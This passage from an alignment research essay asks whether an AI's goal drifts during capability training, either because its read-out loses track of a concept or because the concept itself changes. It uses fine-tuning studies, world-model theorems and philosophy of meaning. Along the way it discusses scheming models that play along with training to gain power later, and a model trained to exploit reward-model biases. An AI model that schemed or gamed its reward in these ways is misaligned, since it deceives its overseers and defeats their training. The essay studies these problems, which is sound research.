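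Grace's point also casts doubt on the motive for scheming. A paperclip-maximizer that expects training to turn it into a staple-maximizer may see no reason to play along. But then the staple-maximizer would see no reason either, so it would no longer score well and gradient descent wouldn't produce it. The paperclip-maximizer would then have a reason to play along again. Carlsmith doesn't try to fully resolve this loop, but guesses that a paperclip-maximizer that knew it would become a staple-maximizer wouldn't play along. A model that foresaw address drift would face a similar choice, and its decision would depend on how heavily it discounts the changed goal.

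### Goals that training rarely exercises

A read-out can be idle even in a model that isn't scheming. An honest assistant might have a goal about what to do in a flood but be trained only on tasks without floods. The goal's signal then never affects its behaviour in training, so ∂L/∂g is zero, and nothing corrects for any movement in how the model represents floods. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes sparse motivations like this. For instance, an AI might always care about passing faulty software tests, but this affects its behaviour only when a test is faulty.

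The same essay suggests that a goal that is never exercised might instead atrophy. A schemer that never needs to do anything except get reward could eventually become a model that simply seeks reward, because it would be simpler to drop the circuitry for circumstances that never arise. The goal might then disappear before it had time to drift. Which happens first depends on how fast regularization removes unused weights compared with how fast capability training moves the representation, and this could vary between training methods.

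An agent may also use a read-out for some purposes during training but not for others. For example, it might use one coin signal both to collect coins in short training games and to evaluate plans for the next century. Training would correct the signal in the games, but this would keep it accurate for the century-long plans only if corrections learned on one kind of input carry over to another. Researchers have studied this question directly in image classifiers.

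### Features that move where the training data is

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a trained network to a new task. One freezes the network's features (the activity just before the output) and trains only a new read-out. The other, full fine-tuning, trains the features and the read-out together. On images like those in the training set, full fine-tuning had a slightly higher average accuracy, 85% against 83%. On ten sets of test images that differed from the training images, such as satellite photographs of Africa and Europe after training on North America, its average accuracy was lower, 59% against 66%.

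Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, in which a matrix B turns an input x into features Bx and a head v combines these into an answer. At each step, gradient descent changes B by an amount proportional to

v × (error on x) × xᵀ.

The last factor means that the features change only for inputs that overlap with the training inputs. If an input u is perpendicular to all of them, Bu stays the same throughout training. Training also fits the head to the changed features of the training inputs, so the head then gives wrong outputs for features that haven't changed.

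A case with two inputs shows the size of the effect. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, the network's single feature already computes this sum, and the head starts at 0.5 when it should be 1. In every training example, x₂ is zero. Training only the head brings it to 1, which makes the network correct on every input. Training both together raises the feature's weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.20 and the head from 0.5 to 0.83. These multiply to 1, so the network fits its training data perfectly. But the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the network returns only 83% of the right answer when x₁ is zero.

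A goal's read-out that training corrects in short games would be like this head. It would follow the coin representation as it moved in the games, but could misread coins in situations unlike any game, such as the century-long plans. More training wouldn't necessarily help. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, fine-tuning from a random head produces errors outside the training data at every point in the run, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

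A wholly idle read-out would do better under the same theory. Neither the read-out nor the features of inputs unlike the training data would change, so it would still read those features correctly. It would misread only inputs like the training data, where its value makes no difference. This would help a schemer, whose goal concerns a future very unlike training. In real networks, however, the features of unfamiliar inputs can move too. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier to recognize types of animal, its features moved by an average of 0.0188 for new images of the kinds of animal in the training set and 0.0167 for kinds that were not in it. The features of the unfamiliar images moved less, as the theory predicts, but still about 89% as far. The representation of the distant future may therefore change as well, and an idle read-out could misread it.

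These results only partly carry over to capability training. The distortion is worst when the head starts out random, because its large early errors pass back into the features. Training the head first and then everything together moved the features about a twentieth as far in the same classifier, and it gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of test. Capability training is closer to this second case, because it usually continues with read-outs that already work.

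### What later work found

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the analysis to transformers, using an approximation that treats the network as nearly linear around its starting point. In its formula, prediction errors passed back through the head move the features. The features move less when the head is already accurate, because the errors are smaller, and when the head's weights are larger, because a smaller change in the features then produces the same change in the output. The formula has no term for a read-out that doesn't affect the loss, so we can infer that such a read-out does not limit how far the features move.

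The damage varies a lot between models. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), a study of networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, full fine-tuning did worse than a read-out on frozen features in 28 of 109 comparisons. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 cases, while CBraMod gained in 19 of 25. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to distorted features and suggests that the two models responded differently because of how they were first trained.

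A well-prepared read-out protects features in ordinary fine-tuning, but it may not in reinforcement learning. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia with a reward model and found that its output read-out finished changing sooner than any other part of the network. Tomihari then trained the read-out first, as in the two-step method for image classifiers. This sped up learning, but the features moved just as far as they did without the first step. The comparison covers one model and measures how far the features moved, not whether any concept became unreadable from its old address.

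### Do other read-outs hold the concept in place?

The main objection to the case for address drift is that a goal is rarely the only thing that reads its concept. The parts of the network that predict prices, plan purchases and answer questions about metals would all use "gold coin" too. If training moved the concept, all of them would go wrong and the loss would rise. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it should leave a heavily used concept where it is, and the goal's idle read-out would still point to it without being updated.

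A recent proof gives this objection some support. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a small network that has learned all but one of the features a new task needs and has one tiny spare unit. They assume that the output weights adapt infinitely faster than the features. In that limit, the old features stay fixed while the spare unit turns until it represents the missing one. The output weights on the old features shift temporarily to compensate for what the network hasn't learned yet, then return to their correct values. Read-outs that adapt fast enough can therefore compensate during new learning and leave the old features unchanged. Tomihari's finding that the output read-out changes soonest roughly resembles this, though the difference in speed is far from infinite. Boursier and Flammarion also assume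 that the features are all perpendicular, and they note that training both layers at the same rate can change the old features substantially.

The active read-outs would hold a concept in place only if they were fixed themselves, and they aren't. The concept and its active read-outs can rotate together without adding error, and they don't need to move at the same moment. If the coin representation turns by 30 degrees all at once, a unit of shininess produces a squared error of 0.25 in every active read-out. If it turns one degree at a time and the active read-outs catch up after each degree, the thirty errors add up to less than 0.01. Gradual movement therefore meets almost no resistance, and only the idle read-out ends up out of place. This argument doesn't explain why the concept would turn in the first place. The turning has to come from new learning or from the randomness of training,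 and either might be slow.

An idle read-out can become wrong even if the concept's representation doesn't move. Two read-outs with different weights can return the same values if the weights differ only in dimensions where the activity never varies. Suppose the price predictor gives no weight to such a dimension, while the goal's read-out gives it a weight of 0.4. If the model then learns to represent the exchange rate in that dimension, the goal's signal will start to include 0.4 times the exchange rate. If the price predictor had the same unwanted weight, training on its prediction errors would remove it.

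The objection is therefore strongest for concepts that the model uses constantly and that sit in a crowded region of activation space, since moving them disturbs many read-outs and leaves few quiet dimensions for new features. "Gold coin" might be such a concept in a model that trades metals. If a goal points to something the model seldom uses, fewer working read-outs surround that concept, and little keeps its representation from moving.

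## The case that the read-out keeps up and the concept itself changes

When many parts of a network read a concept, the concept is hard to move, but mistakes in it also do more damage because every part that reads it repeats them. Training therefore tends to correct the concept without moving it. If a goal reads the same concept, the goal's signal changes too, even though its own weights do not. The case for referent drift rests on this point and on the claim that getting better at tasks requires a better model of the world, which may draw the boundaries of its concepts differently.

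### One correction for twenty readers

Suppose twenty parts of a network read the concept "gold coin", each with a weight of 1, to predict prices, masses, reactions to acid and so on. The concept returns 1 for a plated coin, but the correct output for all twenty readers is 0. Training can fix this by changing s, the weight with which a feature for plating feeds into the coin concept, or by giving each reader its own correction for plating, u. Each reader's output for a plated coin is 1 + s + u, so the error disappears when s + u = −1.

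With half the squared error as the loss, plain gradient descent changes each u in proportion to one reader's error, but s in proportion to the sum of all twenty errors. So s moves twenty times as fast, and the error reaches zero with s at about −0.95 and each u at about −0.05. The goal has no correction of its own, so it now returns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for a plated coin. It now gives plated coins almost no value, although its own signal never affected the loss.

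The effect is weaker under Adam, which evens out the sizes of steps. Adam would move s and u equally, so both would stop at −0.5 and the goal would give a plated coin half credit. The effect is also weaker if the readers need different values. If ten of the twenty depend only on how a coin looks, they still need a 1 for plated coins, and under plain gradient descent the goal ends up returning 0.52. The example also assumes that solid coins in the training data keep the readers' original weights at 1. But gradient descent always adds up the errors of everything that reads a feature, so a widely shared mistake puts strong pressure on what the concept covers. No comparable pressure makes the concept rotate, since rotation alone helps none of the readers.

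The nearest published argument is in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which imagines training an AI to value diamonds. The AI first learns a world model from a large body of data, then gets rewards near diamonds in mazes, chess games and other tasks. Each reward strengthens the use of the diamond concept that guided the AI there, which gives that concept "job security" against the more alien concepts the AI learns later. This protection requires the goal to be in use during training. A schemer's goal is idle then, so whether its concept survives depends on the other parts of the model that use it.

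### What better performance requires of a world model

The claim about capability has a mathematical version. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite set of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability. An agent receives goals consisting of up to n steps in sequence. If it achieves every such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, then its choices alone reveal each transition probability P with an error of at most

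√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on some fraction of pushes. The agent can press a left button and then aim for the door to open on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or press a right button and aim for more than k. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. If it switches from right to left when k reaches about 70, we can infer from its choices that the door opens about 70% of the time.

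The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate this information must be. For a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.0105 when n is 5,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

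*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough for the theorem to hold.

The result does not cover every agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate effects of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Even a far-sighted agent may know little about rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound at n = 51 is about 0.021, about twice P. This matters for referent drift because borderline cases of a concept are often rare. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

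### More accurate need not mean re-carved

Both theorems assume a fixed set of states. An agent that improves its estimate for the door from 60% to 70% has a more accurate model but the same concepts of "door", "push" and "open". So neither theorem implies that a more capable agent will draw the boundaries of its concepts differently.

Improving accuracy pushes a model to re-carve a concept only where its tasks depend on differences that the concept ignores. Take the earlier collection of 60 solid coins and 30 plated ones, and suppose a dealer pays 100 for a solid coin and 1 for a plated one. A model that lumps them together minimizes its squared error by predicting the average price of 67. It is then wrong by 33 on every solid coin and by 66 on every plated one, however much data it sees. It can remove this error only by distinguishing the two kinds. If the task is to count the coins in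 a box, the distinction doesn't help.

Some concepts should survive even then. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain the connection between them with different hidden variables. They prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be computable from the second's, whatever variable the second agent uses, only if the first agent's variable meets two conditions. It must account for everything that links the two observations, and it must be possible to work out from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other.

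"Solid gold" roughly meets both conditions for a density test and an acid test, since either test reveals whether a coin is solid gold, and being solid gold explains why the tests agree. "Looks like a gold coin" meets neither condition. A coin's density doesn't reveal its appearance, and appearance doesn't explain why the two tests still agree among things that look like gold coins. So the theorem suggests that rough early concepts based on appearance are more likely to change than concepts that already capture what makes their members behave alike. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that people and separately trained networks seem to converge on many of the same concepts, which suggests that ordinary concepts are fairly stable.

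The guarantee assumes that the two agents already agree in their predictions, but capability training changes a model's predictions. Also, even if a concept can be computed from the new model, the goal's read-out may not compute it. For example, if a model came to track the speeds of molecules, the temperature could still be computed from the model, but a read-out fitted to the old temperature signal could miss it, which would be address drift.

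### Splitting, merging, moving and replacing

When a concept splits, one category becomes several. In *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong lists the step from the ideal gas law to van der Waals's law among examples of how physical models change. The ideal gas law treats equal amounts of every gas alike, while van der Waals's law has separate constants for each gas. A goal about "gas" might then respond to all the new categories or mostly to one. *Reward splintering for AI design* explains why this could be common. Labels such as "happiness" mostly describe bundles of features that tend to occur together. When the features stop occurring together, the label fits less well, and so does a reward defined in terms of it.

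Two concepts can also merge into one. Astronomers once had separate names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which turned out to be Venus. If an agent wanted to photograph the evening star and its read-out followed the merged concept, it would start photographing Venus before dawn too.

A boundary can also move while the number of categories stays the same. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article about how to specify a goal for an AI that makes diamonds, discusses whether chimpanzees are persons. As long as people are the only minds considered, "person" needs no finer definition. Once a model describes minds by their parts, the category must either include or exclude creatures that have only some of those parts. Defining a person by a frontal cortex of a certain size, for instance, settles how much chimpanzees matter to any agent that cares about persons. On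 Arbital's view, redrawing such a boundary answers a moral question as well as a factual one.

In the most drastic case, the new theory has no such item. In an Arbital example, an AI counts diamonds as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The evidence for nuclei and quantum effects doesn't fit any simple universe of that kind. The simplest remaining explanation is that the AI is observing a simulation run by an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms. So the AI tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation and ignores the carbon around it.

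A neural network isn't restricted to one kind of hypothesis in this way, so it is more likely to replace the concept of an atom than to invent such a computer. Its goal's read-out may then respond to nothing, or it may respond to whatever has replaced that concept, and only the second outcome is referent drift.

### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc treats replacement as a problem an agent must solve before it can plan. The agent has assigned a value to each state of its old model, but it now believes a new model with different states. De Blanc proposes a map φ that gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

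To find φ, the method also builds a map in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the action in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. The method starts from random maps and makes small changes that reduce the total mismatch. It uses only how the states connect to one another and to what the agent sees, not their names.

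De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It first believes the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the two ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one. It matched new place 2 with old place 2, new place 4 with old place 3, and the middle place about equally with old places 2 and 3. The right-hand end therefore keeps a value of 1 and everywhere else gets 0. If the method had matched new place 4 with the old right-hand end, the old model would have wrongly predicted that the agent sees the end wall from there.

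The match is imperfect because four places can't behave exactly like five. In the new model, for example, a step to the right from the middle place always leads to place 4. When translated through the old model with de Blanc's figures, the same step leads to place 4 only 36% of the time and to the right-hand end about 50% of the time.

Even a careful translation could introduce referent drift. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand at old place 2. The same map gives a value of 1 to new place 2 and 0.503 to the middle place. The agent would then put about half as much value on the middle place, which its old model didn't contain. The 0.503 comes from a search for the best overall match, not from anything in the original goal.

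De Blanc offers the method as a starting point, since it covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. The agent in that method tries to translate its old goal into the new model, but a trained network may have no such step. Its existing weights connect the goal to a concept in the world model. If that connection still works perfectly after the model changes, the goal takes on the concept's new boundaries without any comparison with the old ones.

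### Concepts only as fine as training required

Jozdien (2024) argues in *The Pointer Resolution Problem* that a goal's eventual meaning can be undetermined from the start. The post imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks if animals have souls. The altruist cares about something, but "soul" is a poor pointer to it. A helpful modern reader could explain theories of moral status or simply answer the underlying question with a yes or no.

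Jozdien expects similar trouble in neural networks because they learn a concept only as precisely as their training requires. The post considers a proposal to find an AI's concept of human values, or some other good target, and connect the AI's search for plans directly to it. This might work for a while, but as the model learns more concepts related to the target, the pointer could resolve in any of several ways, and the original connection doesn't determine which.

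If a network's training data has included no plated coins, "solid gold coin" and "coin with a gold surface" fit that data equally well. The concept will probably settle on solid gold if later training includes many sales to dealers, but it may settle on the gold surface if that training includes arranging museum displays. In either case, a goal that reads the concept will take on its new meaning, so what the AI ends up pursuing depends on which tasks its developers chose for other reasons.

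Jozdien suggests keeping the target in use throughout training, for example by making it part of the reward, so that the model learns more precise versions of it as its abilities grow. This needs a good specification of the target, and it would not help a schemer, because a schemer's reward doesn't depend on what its goal refers to.

One commenter objected that science now produces fewer major upheavals, which suggests that our present concepts fit the world fairly well. Another replied that physicists were satisfied with their theories in the late nineteenth century, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. For a network, the more relevant question is how well its concepts fit the world when the goal attaches to them. If a goal forms early, while the world model is crude, later training determines more of what the goal refers to.

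### A better concept at place B

In the cases so far, the concept changes in place, but it could also stay the same while a better one forms elsewhere in the world model. Harth's *Inner Alignment*, an introductory post on how trained models can acquire unintended goals, considers a model whose goal is a pointer to a flawed representation. Even if the model learns enough to recognize the flaw, it won't redirect the pointer, because its goal is whatever the pointer currently targets. The discussion of the post gives a simple version of this case. The goal points to place A in the world model, a better representation of the intended target forms at place B, and the model has no reason to switch.

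Gradient descent could still move the pointer to B, much as it replaced the crude coin detector with a pointer in Hubinger's account, but only if reading A reduces reward. If the goal is idle, the pointer stays at A. Meanwhile, each of the other readers makes fewer errors by reading B, so training shifts their weights from A to B. As their weights shift, less of the loss depends on A. Once none of them reads A, training no longer corrects A if it becomes distorted.

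Weight decay then shrinks both the weights that produce A and the goal's read-out. With the settings used earlier, each falls to about 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps, so the goal's coin signal falls to about 14%. New features can also move into the space that A occupied, because no active reader depends on it. If the model starts to represent the exchange rate there at full strength, the goal's signal will contain 0.37 of the exchange rate and only 0.14 of the old coin concept. If B covers the same objects as A did, this is pure address drift, since the concept has moved but kept its meaning. If B is also more refined, both kinds of drift have happened.

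One reason to take the pure case seriously is Arbital's prediction that an AI will find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers any new physics about what diamonds are. Such a change could lead the readers to move to B without changing what the concept covers.

A could also survive. A commenter on Jozdien's post noted that a language model has concepts such as vampires and unicorns because it has to predict what people write about them. It would likewise keep the concept of a soul, even if it had little use for souls in its own predictions about the world. The goal would then still read the old concept with its old meaning. Comparing the goal's signal with the concept that guides the rest of the network would show a mismatch that looks like address drift, even though the goal hasn't changed.

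So referent drift requires the network to improve the concept at A instead of building a new one at B. In the example with twenty readers, correcting the shared concept was fastest when they all needed the same change. But the network can correct the concept at A only if the necessary information reaches A. A transformer computes its layers in order, so a concept formed in layer 10 can't use knowledge about metals that the network works out only in layer 20. The improved concept would have to form in a later layer, and an idle goal reading layer 10 would still read the old one.

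### Does refinement leave the original cases alone?

Even if all of this is right, refinement may not change the goal in any way that matters. A model that learns about plating still counts solid gold coins as gold coins, so perhaps its goal has only become more definite. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* supports a version of this objection. In its story, the AI steers towards diamonds more strongly the more clearly it recognizes them, so it comes to favour typical ones. If the same motive guides the AI once it is smarter, it will seek futures with typical diamonds, and nobody has to specify what purity or atomic arrangement a diamond needs.

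The objection is strongest when the network had not seen the difficult cases before it refined the concept. If it had never seen a plated coin, learning to exclude plated coins reverses none of its earlier judgements, though the old goal may already have determined whether they counted. In the collection of 100 objects, however, the old concept covered 30 plated coins that the new one excludes, so refinement changed how some of the original cases were classified.

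How much the difficult cases matter also depends on how the agent pursues its goal. An agent that wants a few typical diamonds will be satisfied before and after almost any refinement, but one that wants as many as possible ends up at borderline cases, as in the plated coin example. Arbital's borderline case for diamonds is carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A model that doesn't represent neutrons can't separate the two, while in a model that does, the concept of carbon has to either include carbon-14 or exclude it. The story about typical diamonds explicitly does not attempt to build an agent that makes as many as it can.

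The objection is weakest against replacement. If a new theory has no atoms or souls, the original cases need translating too, and even the clearest example of the old concept may have no counterpart in the new theory. Replacement is probably much rarer in capability training than a model learning to tell two metals apart.

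## The case that the two kinds of drift cannot be separated

The arguments for address drift and for referent drift both assume that a goal has its own read-out, that this read-out is attached to a concept whose meaning doesn't depend on the goal, and that there is a fact about whether that meaning has changed. A critic could reject any of these assumptions, and if the critic is right, the question of which drift is more likely might have no answer.

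### Goals made of habits

Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, calls an agent's goal-directedness clean if its mind divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The engine includes the world model and the ability to reason about means, and a new goal redirects it without changing it. Goal-directedness is messy if it comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, which makes the goals hard to distinguish from the skills or beliefs. Carlsmith treats the difference as a spectrum and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, though the same rules would work badly in cryptocurrency. Training on a limited range of tasks could likewise favour habits.

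An agent might collect gold coins through twenty habits, such as reaching towards yellow gleams, opening drawers and lingering near tills. Each habit responds to its own cue, and nothing in the agent reads the concept "gold coin". Training might strengthen some habits and weaken others until the agent mostly collects brass buttons. This change would involve neither a read-out missing its concept (address drift) nor a concept coming to cover different things (referent drift).

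Carlsmith's brick-stacking altruist shows how values and skills can be hard to tell apart. Carlsmith suggests that after a million years, the altruist might feel a visceral revulsion at badly stacked bricks. That revulsion is a value, but it is plausibly also part of the skill, because it makes mistakes hard to overlook. Carlsmith also describes an animal rights activist who works at a factory farm to earn money for donations, while a similar machine adjusts the activist's brain to do the job better. Carlsmith can imagine the activist becoming hard-hearted towards the animals nearby but still caring enough to donate. The activist's concept of suffering may no longer cover those animals, which would be referent drift, or the activist may still recognize their suffering but no longer respond to it, which would be closer to address drift. If noticing suffering and minding it were never separate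 processes, neither description fits.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that a goal need not be fully encoded inside the agent. A mouse could learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow, so its surroundings are part of what makes cheese its goal. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

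This experiment is weak evidence against read-outs. Separately trained networks can carry out the same computation with very different weights, as the nine copies of Pythia did, so each network could have its own code even if no code is common to all of them. Drift concerns changes in a single network during training.

### Signs of a pointer

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about whether trained models can have pointer-like goals. The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers in some kinds of training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on made-up documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited biases it had only read about.

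Habits alone can't easily explain this, because the model had never practised exploiting those biases. The result fits the idea that the model's behaviour draws on its beliefs about what reward models prefer, so that a new belief leads to new behaviour without further practice. The experiment shows that training can produce something like a pointer, but because the researchers set out to build a model with this objective, it doesn't show how often ordinary training does. The model may also have learned something looser, such as acting out whatever the documents described. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* gives another example of a model acting on goals that were absent from its fine-tuning data.

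The way a small network represents its goal can fall between clean and messy. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels, or groups of units, that track the cheese in a network trained to find cheese in a maze. Editing these channels can send the network to a square the researchers choose. The network's average score for how readily it takes the path to that square, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

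If a goal has many read-outs, some can stop tracking the concept while others still track it. Drift is then a matter of degree, but each read-out can still miss its concept or follow it to a new meaning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a rough map from a language model moving through a grid, including the approximate location of its target, and found that the model's actions broadly fitted the map. When the model reasoned, its activity shifted from this spatial information towards the choice of its next move, so a measurement of drift would have to compare the same stage of reasoning before and after training.

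Carlsmith also suggests that scheming may require a cleaner goal than ordinary helpfulness does. A helpful model can rely heavily on good habits, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will lead to power, and it has to be ready to stop when that calculation changes. So if a model is scheming, its goal is less likely to be just a bundle of habits. This also makes scheming less likely if training tends to produce messy goals.

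### Meaning that depends on use

The definition of address drift assumes that a pattern of activity has a meaning, which raises the question of what gives it one. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an answer based on mainstream theories in the philosophy of cognitive science. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it doesn't represent fire for a system unless the system uses that information. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. According to these theories, its standard of correctness comes from a history of evolution or learning that selected it for a particular job. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the job of detecting edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

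In the earlier example, a rotation mixes shininess into the goal's coin signal. The agent still ranks possible futures by this signal, so if meaning depends on use, the signal arguably now means the mixture, at least for the goal. In that case, the goal's referent has changed, rather than the goal having missed an unchanged concept, and "address drift" and "referent drift" describe the same event.

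This challenge is harder to dismiss if reference needs upkeep. A fuel gauge indicates how much fuel is in the tank because a float, some wiring and a needle keep the reading matched to the fuel level, and because somebody repairs these parts when they fail. An idle read-out might drift because nothing repairs it. But if nothing maintains the goal's link to coins, it is hard to say why coins are its proper target and the mixture is a mistake.

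One reply is based on the goal's training history. If gradient descent originally connected the goal to the coin concept because doing so earned reward, the read-out acquired the function of tracking coins. Its later failure to track them is then an error like the neuron's, even though training no longer corrects it.

This reply has an awkward consequence. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out the same problem for theories that tie reference to training on human feedback. Suppose a model is already optimal, so that feedback training changes none of its weights. On such a theory, the trained copy could refer to things in the world while an identical untrained copy could not. Similarly, one network's goal might drift from coins to the mixture of coins and shininess, while an identical network learned the mixture as its goal from the start. On this reply, the first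 network's goal would be mistaken and the second's correct because of their histories, though both would act alike in every future situation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more general question of whether a system with the right internal organization but the wrong history can represent anything.

A better test is to compare the goal with another part of the network that currently uses the concept, such as the price predictor. The two stop agreeing after address drift but not after referent drift, however we interpret their signals.

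In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a good theory of meaning for neural networks should help predict what happens when we intervene on their internal states. A theory that treats the two drifts as one event does badly by this standard. Connecting the goal to the signal the price predictor now uses would change the agent's preferences after address drift, but would change nothing after referent drift, because the goal already receives an equivalent signal.

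A more radical critic could deny that there is any meaning to keep or lose. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that a model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. The paper argues that having a famous boxer as its main cause wouldn't be enough for the vector to represent him, since effects don't in general represent their causes. If this is right, neither drift can occur as originally defined. But the comparison between the goal and the price predictor still works, because it involves only signals and their effects.

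The comparison fails if only the goal uses the concept, because there is no other part of the network to compare it with. We then cannot distinguish a concept that has moved from one that has changed. This situation is most plausible when the goal is about something that the model's tasks never involve.

### Learning about gold or wanting something else

In the earlier example of referent drift, the concept "gold coin" came to exclude plated coins. On one view, the world fixes what a concept refers to, so "gold coin" always referred to coins made of a certain metal, and the model was wrong about the plated ones. Learning to exclude them corrected that mistake without any referent drift. On another view, a concept refers to whatever the model sorts under it, so the goal used to cover plated coins and no longer does. People who hold these different views could still agree about every weight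 in the network and everything the agent will do.

The first view fits many ordinary cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they learned of it from others. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, an astronaut who sets out for the Evening Star is going to Venus, whether or not the astronaut knows it. For other concepts, how the model itself sorts things seems to matter more. Søgaard argues that a model's internal map of how colours relate naturally fixes what colour words refer to, while a chain of speakers more naturally fixes what a name refers to. If goals work the same way, a goal about a particular person could survive almost any change in the model's beliefs about that person, but a goal about redness would change if the model moved the boundary between red and orange.

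The model's concept may also never have been the human one. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks may have partly or wholly alien concepts because they learn under such different pressures from humans. The concept researchers labelled "gold coin" might have meant "thing a dealer will pay gold prices for" from the start. If so, a model that stopped counting plated coins would be correcting a mistake by its own standard, even though researchers scoring it against their old labels would see a change.

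Sometimes even the facts about the world don't settle what a goal refers to. Suppose an agent learned to make diamonds in an environment where every carbon atom was carbon-12, and it then comes across carbon-13, which has one more neutron and forms the same bonds. Every atom it has handled was both carbon and carbon-12, so "turn carbon into diamond" and "turn carbon-12 into diamond" fit its training equally well. (Natural carbon is about 1% carbon-13, so an agent trained on real diamonds would have handled some without knowing it, which favours the broader reading.) A wider purpose might decide the question, since carbon-13 will do for drill bits but not for an experiment that needs identical nuclei. Without such a purpose, any method of extending the goal, including de Blanc's map between models, adds an assumption that the goal didn't contain.

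The agent will still do something with the new atoms. If its concept of carbon depends on how atoms bond, the goal's read-out will return the same value for both kinds, and the agent will make diamonds from either. Researchers could give a saved copy of the old network the same atoms to see whether training has changed the response. If it hasn't, it makes no practical difference that the old goal had no definite answer about carbon-13. Plated coins are different because the old network already counted them and the new one doesn't.

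### Dividing lines that carry values

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that what people care about can't be fully separated from how they divide up possibilities. One of the paper's examples is Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish household and later became an atheist. Her conscious thoughts and feelings are secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different meal. Aronowitz argues that Masha is ambivalent because part of her old way of life survives in the options she considers.

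Another example is Hamza, who always chooses the option he expects to help birds most. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double ones and chooses double, because single panes are on average slightly worse for birds. Hamza knows that a visible coating would protect birds much better, but he doesn't divide his options by coating. If he regularly overlooks distinctions that matter to birds, Aronowitz would say that his explicit values favour birds but his way of dividing the world doesn't.

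Aronowitz's argument depends on where these divisions come from. In one study the paper cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving object changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe motion. Such habits don't follow from what a person currently values, but they affect which choices the person notices.

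Aronowitz makes an exception for some artificial agents. Imagine a designer who first decides to reward an agent for escaping hedge mazes quickly, then chooses a simplified map for it to plan with. The best map is the one with the highest value of

(expected result of the best plan made with the map) − (cost of computing with the map).

An agent that trims the hedges would need a map that includes their heights, while one that only walks through the maze could use a flat floor plan. Each map reflects its agent's reward and no other values. By contrast, training shapes a large network's world model to predict text and perform many tasks, mostly without regard to the goal that later points into it. By Aronowitz's criteria, such a network seems closer to a person than to the maze walker, though the paper doesn't draw this conclusion about language models.

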